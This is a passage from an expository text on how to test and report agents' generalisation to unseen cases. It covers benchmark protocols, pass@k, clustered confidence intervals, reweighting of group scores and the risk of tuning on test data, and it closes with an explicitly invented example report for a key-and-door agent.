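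The system groups related tasks, writes one program for the whole group, and fills in details such as names and amounts for each task. It stores reusable parts of successful programs as skills and can merge similar ones. For example, it might combine separate routines for logging in to a phone and to a payment service into one that works for any application. A new application can therefore share much of its procedure with familiar ones. On the harder tasks, the system scored 15.8 points higher than a version that wrote programs without this growing collection of skills.

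The agent can also read about how a new application works. For each group of tasks, the system retrieves the 20 most relevant entries from AppWorld's documentation, along with up to 20 stored skills. In the key example, this would be like giving the agent written instructions for the grey key.

Feedback probably matters even more. After the system writes a program, a validator runs it and compares the outcome with the task's true goal. If the program fails, the system receives the error messages or other results and has up to three rounds to repair it. Repeated attempts can hide a large difference in first-attempt success. If each attempt had an independent 70% chance of success on normal tasks and 60% on harder ones, four attempts would raise the rates to 99.2% and 97.4%, shrinking the difference from 10 points to less than two.

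Real repairs aren't independent attempts, so these figures only illustrate the effect. But the feedback makes this test different from *AgentSWE*, where builders received feedback only on the development cases. The AppWorld result shows that a system with documentation, reusable code and a reliable check on its answers can handle new applications almost as well as familiar ones. An agent in ordinary use would often have the documentation, but seldom a program that could check its answers against the correct outcome. The system can also add to its collection of skills after each group of tasks it solves. If it did so during the test, Gmail was new to it only until it had solved its first Gmail tasks.

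## How to report results from different tests

Readers can compare two success rates only if they know which cases went into each. Kirk and colleagues treat a benchmark as an environment combined with an evaluation protocol, so one environment can support many benchmarks. A paper that gives only a DoorKey score leaves out the key colours, their proportions and what the agent saw in training.

### Obstacle Tower's three protocols

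Obstacle Tower is a 3D video game in which an agent climbs a tower by solving puzzles, avoiding hazards and finding keys for locked doors. A seed number generates the floors, and a visual theme sets their textures and shapes. *Obstacle Tower* (Juliani, Khalifa and colleagues, 2019) defines three tests, each with its own name and procedure.

| Test | Training | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No generalisation | One fixed tower | The same tower, with five random seeds for the agent |
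| Weak generalisation | 100 towers | Five new towers, five attempts at each |
| Strong generalisation | 100 towers in certain themes | New towers in a theme absent from training |

Juliani and colleagues recommend two tests. A matched test on held-out cases measures weak generalisation, and a test that uses only an unseen theme measures strong generalisation. They also ask anyone who uses a single fixed tower to say so.

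The same trained agents took all three tests. They were trained with either PPO or Rainbow, an extended form of the deep Q-network. Scores are the average number of floors completed.

| Agent | Fixed tower | New towers | New towers and theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, trained on one tower | 5.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| PPO, trained on 100 towers | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Rainbow, trained on one tower | 7.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
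| Rainbow, trained on 100 towers | 4.8 | 3.4 | 0.8 |

Rainbow trained on one tower beats Rainbow trained on 100 by 2.2 floors on the fixed tower and loses by 2.4 on new towers. If Juliani and colleagues had averaged these two tests, the agents would have scored 4.0 and 4.1 floors, which would have hidden both differences. With the new theme, every agent averages less than one floor, so their scores barely differ.

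Human scores are a useful reference. Volunteers with five minutes of practice averaged 15.6 floors on new towers and 9.3 when the theme was also new. The new theme is therefore playable, although people also did worse with it.

### Three recent reports

Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, trained a small language model to handle customer requests in a simulated back office where tools sometimes fail. Training compared eight attempts at each request. In the "paired" version all eight attempts faced the same schedule of faults, and in the "independent" version each had its own. Sakib then tested the trained agents under several named regimes, including one without faults. Three of the others show how much the regime matters:

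| Test | Paired | Independent |
|---|---|---|
| Fault types used in training, at a 25% rate | 66.8% | 61.8% |
| Two fault types kept out of training, at a 25% rate | 79.5% | 77.2% |
| First attempt at every change to the records fails | 72.2% | 68.7% |

Both versions did better with unfamiliar faults than with familiar ones, probably because the familiar faults are harder, as they include outages that last for the rest of the episode. Sakib calls the last test a "matched challenge" because it is identical for every agent, which is another sense of "matched". The report also gives the results of each pair of training runs. With familiar faults, the paired version led by 4.0, 1.0 and 10.2 points in the three pairs, so the average lead of 5.1 points is uncertain.

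A report can give a breakdown alongside a pooled rate, as *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (Favreau, Lo and colleagues, 2026) does for a phone-operating agent tested on AndroidWorld, a set of 116 tasks in 20 Android apps. An early version of the agent succeeded in 83.2% of attempts, with a 95% interval from 76.7% to 89.2%. Its success rate was 79.4% on the 90 tasks that ran on cloud emulators, 93.8% on the 16 that ran on real phones, and 100% on the 10 that ran on another emulator. Weighting the three groups equally would give 91.1%. Each task ran in only one environment, so these rates can't show whether real phones are easier to operate or just had easier tasks.

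The final version averaged 98.0% over three runs in which most tasks had new random details, such as names and dates. This is a matched test because the researchers had developed the agent on the same 116 kinds of task, though without those details. On MobileMiniWoB++, a benchmark they had not used in development, the early version scored 64.1% and the final one about 71%. The 95% interval for that improvement is −0.5 to 14.7 points.

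In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) trained a model to judge from frames of a robot's attempt whether the attempt succeeded. Chen warns that "held out" means something different in each of the three test sets.

| Test set | What training left out | Scored episodes | RoboJev | Model before robot training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar type of robot arm | The recording sessions, and two of the eight tasks | 268 | 95.2% | 88.1% |
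| Other labs and robots | Eight combinations of lab, robot, camera and scene | 459 | 78.2% | 79.4% |
| Community videos | Community recordings from the same owners | 135 | 93.3% | not given |

(The first two rows average the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures. The third is plain accuracy.)

Robot training helped with the familiar arm and made no clear difference in other labs. RoboJev dropped by 17 points, but the original model also dropped by nearly nine, so a reader who saw only RoboJev's drop might blame too much of it on the training. Chen also scores the two absent tasks separately, and RoboJev reaches 92.5% on those 80 episodes. One setting supplies 218 of the 459 episodes from other labs, so it heavily affects the score for those labs.

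### What a report needs

| Item | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| The feature that varied, and its values | Treating success in new layouts as evidence about new colours |
| What the agent saw at every stage of training | Counting familiar cases as unseen |
| Episodes, distinct cases and shares in each group | Mistaking a change in the mixture for a change in the agent |
| A score for each group before any total | Hiding failure on a small group |
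| Intervals that allow for repeated cases | Treating ten attempts in one room as ten rooms |
| The action rule, number of attempts and step limit | Crediting the agent with a difference in testing |
| Scores of reference policies on the same cases | Confusing easy cases with skill, or hard cases with poor generalisation |
| How the tester judged success | Confusing the judge's errors with the agent's |
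| How the researchers chose the final version | Reporting a lucky version as a typical one |

An automatic judge can create an apparent generalisation gap. Suppose a robot policy succeeds 90% of the time in both familiar and unfamiliar labs. Suppose the judge recognises successes and failures equally well, with an accuracy of 95.2% in familiar labs and 78.2% in unfamiliar ones. The measured success rates would be 86% and 73%. For a simulated task, the tester can avoid this error by checking the simulator's internal state.

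The number of attempts matters because some papers count a task as solved if any of *k* attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, this measure, called pass@*k*, equals 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Like the repair rounds in AppWorld, it can hide a large difference in first-attempt success. Favreau and colleagues report the 98.0% average, a pass@3 of 100%, and the share of tasks the agent solved in all three runs, which was 94.0%.

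D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) show in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that pass@*k* can reward repeating memorised actions. They recorded successful action sequences from a leading model and wrote a script that repeats them without looking at the screen. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks with fixed starting states, the script scored 71.1% and the model 70.6%. On DigiWorld, their own benchmark, the data, appearance and starting screen change between attempts, and the script scored 6.9% against the model's 45.7%. They also prove that when a task always starts and responds in the same way, the script's expected score equals the model's pass@*k*. A replay script is therefore a good reference policy for checking whether a test can be passed from memory.

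Language models also have an action rule, set by the *temperature*, which controls how often a model departs from its most likely output. At zero it always gives the most likely one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an example with true-or-false questions on which the model's chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between one third and one. Sampled answers are right 67% of the time. At zero temperature the model is right on every question where its chance exceeds one half, which is 75% of them. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because doing so can change the score itself.

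### Intervals when cases repeat

Repeated attempts at one case tend to succeed or fail together. If each pair of *m* attempts has a correlation of ρ, the attempts give as much information about the average as *m*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent attempts. For example, ten attempts in one room with a correlation of 0.5 give about as much information as 1.8 attempts in separate rooms.

A tester can allow for this with a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the results. The computer draws rooms at random from those tested, putting each one back before the next draw, and keeps all the attempts from each room drawn. It then recalculates the success rate, repeats the process thousands of times and takes the range covering the middle 95% of the recalculated rates. Sakib resamples whole tasks in this way, along with pairs of training runs.

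Leaving out a level of resampling can make an interval far too narrow. D'Oro and colleagues simulated tests in which each task template had several configurations and each configuration had several attempts. When they resampled only attempts, their 95% intervals contained the true value 17% of the time. Resampling configurations as well raised this to 56%, and also resampling task templates raised it to 95%. Miller found a similar problem in a reading test with several questions per passage, where accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error.

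Comparisons gain precision when both agents face the same cases. The standard error of the difference is then

SE(A − B) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2ρ × SE(A) × SE(B)),

where ρ is now the correlation between the two agents' results. In the earlier example, B led A by 25 points on 40 unseen cases, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 46. If both agents had faced the same 40 rooms and their results had a correlation of 0.5, the interval would run from about 10 to 40. Repeating each case and averaging can help further. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives an example with 164 programming problems in which averaging repeated answers cuts the error of a paired comparison from 4 points to between 1 and 2.

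An interval reflects only the kinds of variation the tester resampled. D'Oro and colleagues treat their 15 apps as a fixed set, so their intervals apply to those apps, not to new ones. Chen's intervals likewise leave out uncertainty about other labs.

### Comparing scores from two papers

Suppose one paper reports 83% for Agent A on a test with 80% seen cases, and another reports 70% for Agent B on an even mixture. To separate the agents from the tests, a researcher can run one frozen agent on both tests with the same action rule and step limit. The full set of results would be:

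| | Test with 80% seen cases | Test with 50% seen cases |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 83% | 65% |
| Agent B | 76% | 70% |

Re-running B on the first test would show A ahead by 7 points, with the easier test accounting for the other 6 of the 13. Re-running A on the second test would instead lower its score by 18 points and put B ahead by 5. Both calculations are correct, because changing the test affects A more than B. It is therefore best to run both agents on both tests.

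If neither agent is available, a public agent or a script can replace them, but its results may not apply to the original agents. A script that compares colours would score the same on both tests, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the mixture made no difference.

Reweighting needs no new runs. If a paper gives the success rate *r*_g for each group of cases, a reader can choose a common set of shares *q*_g that add up to 1 and calculate

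*P*\* = Σ *q*_g × *r*_g, with SE(*P*\*) = √(Σ *q*_g² × SE(*r*_g)²).

This extends the mixture formula to any number of groups. The standard error assumes that the group estimates are independent. With 160 seen and 40 unseen episodes, reweighting Agent A's result to an even mixture raises its standard error from 2.0 to 3.9 points, because the unseen group's noisier estimate gets more weight.

Reweighting does not make results comparable when a group is missing or when groups with the same name contain different cases. A matched test has no unseen score to reweight. If one paper's unseen keys are grey and another's are purple, weighting both groups at 50% does not make the tests equivalent. The difficulty levels in ManipScope contain different tasks, so equal weights would not make them comparable with another benchmark's levels.

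Separate breakdowns can also omit the score a reader needs. A paper might give one set of scores by key colour and another by room size. A reader who expects grey keys mainly in large rooms needs the score for that combination, which neither breakdown gives. Reweighting also cannot correct for a different action rule or number of attempts. Favreau and colleagues report the AndroidWorld results of their early and final versions side by side but do not calculate the difference, because the runs used different seeds and numbers of attempts.

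### Headline numbers and expected use

A single overall score lets someone choosing among ten agents rank them, which a page of group scores does not. It works well if the report also states the weights and gives the group scores. D'Oro and colleagues average the success rates of their 15 apps equally, so an app with many tasks counts no more than an app with few. Choosing the weights before seeing the results prevents researchers from picking weights that favour their own agent.

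The best weights depend on where the agent will work and how serious each kind of failure is. If 98% of the doors in a building have familiar keys, Agent A will open 94% of all doors and Agent B 80%, even though B does better with unfamiliar keys. Suppose a failure with an unfamiliar key is *c* times as serious as one with a familiar key. If a failure with a familiar key counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss per door is 0.98 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.65*c* for A and 0.98 × 0.20 + 0.02 × 0.40*c* for B. B is the better choice only if *c* is above about 29. A tester can't anticipate every user's doors and losses, but users can do this calculation themselves if they have the group scores.

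### Tuning on the unseen test

Unseen cases gradually lose their value as a test if researchers use them to improve their methods. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) describes this as an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

VQA-CP is a collection of questions about pictures. Its designers gave the answers to each type of question different frequencies in training and testing, which penalises a model that picks answers by how common they were in training. In practice, answers that were common in training tended to be rare in the test. Most published methods exploited this pattern, and many researchers chose their final models on the test set because the benchmark had no separate validation set.

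To demonstrate the problem, Teney, Kafle and colleagues wrote a program that ignores the picture and guesses at random, favouring answers that were rare in training.

| Question type | Random guesses, familiar data | Random guesses, VQA-CP test | Best earlier method listed, VQA-CP test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 55.4% | 83.3% | 72.8% |
| Number | 11.1% | 49.3% | 31.1% |

The low scores on familiar data reveal the trick. Researchers usually missed these drops because they trained a fresh copy of the model on a more balanced dataset before testing it on familiar questions. Teney, Kafle and colleagues recommend testing the same trained model on both kinds of data, across several types and degrees of change. In the earlier example, an agent using the equivalent trick would avoid the red key whenever there were two keys, so it would open every blue door but none of the red ones.

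Even without such a trick, the luck that helped inflate development scores in *AgentSWE* can also inflate scores on unseen cases. Suppose 20 versions of an agent all open 60% of doors with grey keys, and a researcher tests each on 40 separate episodes. The highest of the 20 scores will be about 74% on average.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing the final model. They compare three rules, which would work as follows for an agent trained with red and green keys:

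| Rule | Procedure with keys | Assumption or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | Pick the version that does best in held-out rooms with red and green keys | Assumes that new colours resemble the old ones |
| Leave one domain out | Train on red and test on green, then the reverse; pick the settings with the best average and retrain on both | Assumes that new colours differ from the old ones much as red differs from green |
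| Test-domain validation | Pick the version that does best with grey keys | Uses information about the test |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider test-domain validation a valid benchmarking method. They ask researchers who use it to label the results accordingly and to limit access to the test data. In their own experiments, they allow each method 20 looks at the test data. The rule for choosing models can determine whether a method appears to work. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) cites their finding that most of the reported gains on Colored MNIST, a set of coloured digits, vanish when researchers choose models without the test data.

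The same paper also describes reserving a separate domain for choosing the model. A researcher could choose a version of the agent by its results with blue keys, then test it with grey ones. Adding more test colours also helps, since it is harder to fit several at once. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) measures leakage as the extra test accuracy gained by choosing the model on the test data, and finds that this leakage shrinks as the number of test domains grows.

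Researchers who have already looked at their test cases can at least say so. Sakib states that calibration and a pilot run had used the test tasks, and Chen states that the RoboJev test sets could be inspected during development. Favreau and colleagues made 27 rounds of changes on AndroidWorld before testing on seeds they had set aside.

### A model report for the key agent

The agent, the tests and all the results in this example are invented.

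The researchers trained five agents independently in the same 2,000 rooms on a 6 × 6 grid, half with red keys and half with green. The test uses 100 new layouts of the same size. Each layout appears with keys in the two colours seen in training and in three unseen colours (purple, yellow and grey). The door always matches the key's colour. Every agent attempts each layout once in each colour, for a total of 1,000 episodes with seen colours and 1,500 with unseen colours.

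The agents sample their actions from their learned probabilities, as in training. They have 250 steps per episode and no memory between episodes. The simulator records a success when an agent reaches the goal.

| Keys | Successes | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 470 of 500 | 94.0% | 91% to 97% |
| Green | 465 of 500 | 93.0% | 90% to 96% |
| All seen colours | 935 of 1,000 | 93.5% | 91% to 96% |
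| Purple | 390 of 500 | 78.0% | 68% to 86% |
| Yellow | 345 of 500 | 69.0% | 58% to 79% |
| Grey | 240 of 500 | 48.0% | 35% to 61% |
| All unseen colours | 975 of 1,500 | 65.0% | 55% to 74% |
| Expected use (80% seen, 20% unseen) | | 87.8% | 85% to 90% |

The difference between seen and unseen colours is 28.5 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 38. The intervals come from resampling the five agents and whole layouts. They apply only to these three unseen colours, not to new colours in general. Before the test, the researchers fixed the weights for expected use based on the doors in the building where the agent will work.

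| Reference policy, same layouts | Seen colours | Unseen colours |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | 2% | 2% |
| Script that compares key and door colours | 99% | 99% |
| Agents trained with all five colours | 93% | 92% |

To choose the training settings, the researchers compared how often 20 combinations succeeded with blue keys in 50 other rooms. Blue keys appear in neither the training rooms nor the test. The researchers then froze the five agents and ran the test once. In a secondary test, the same agents always took their most likely action and succeeded with 91% of seen keys and 58% of unseen ones.

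The agents trained with all five colours do almost equally well on both groups, so the unseen colours are not much harder in themselves and most of the 28.5-point drop comes from unfamiliarity. A reader who expects unfamiliar keys half the time can calculate a success rate of 79%. The report does not give the plain pooled rate, which would be 76.4% and depends on the choice to test three new colours and two old ones.
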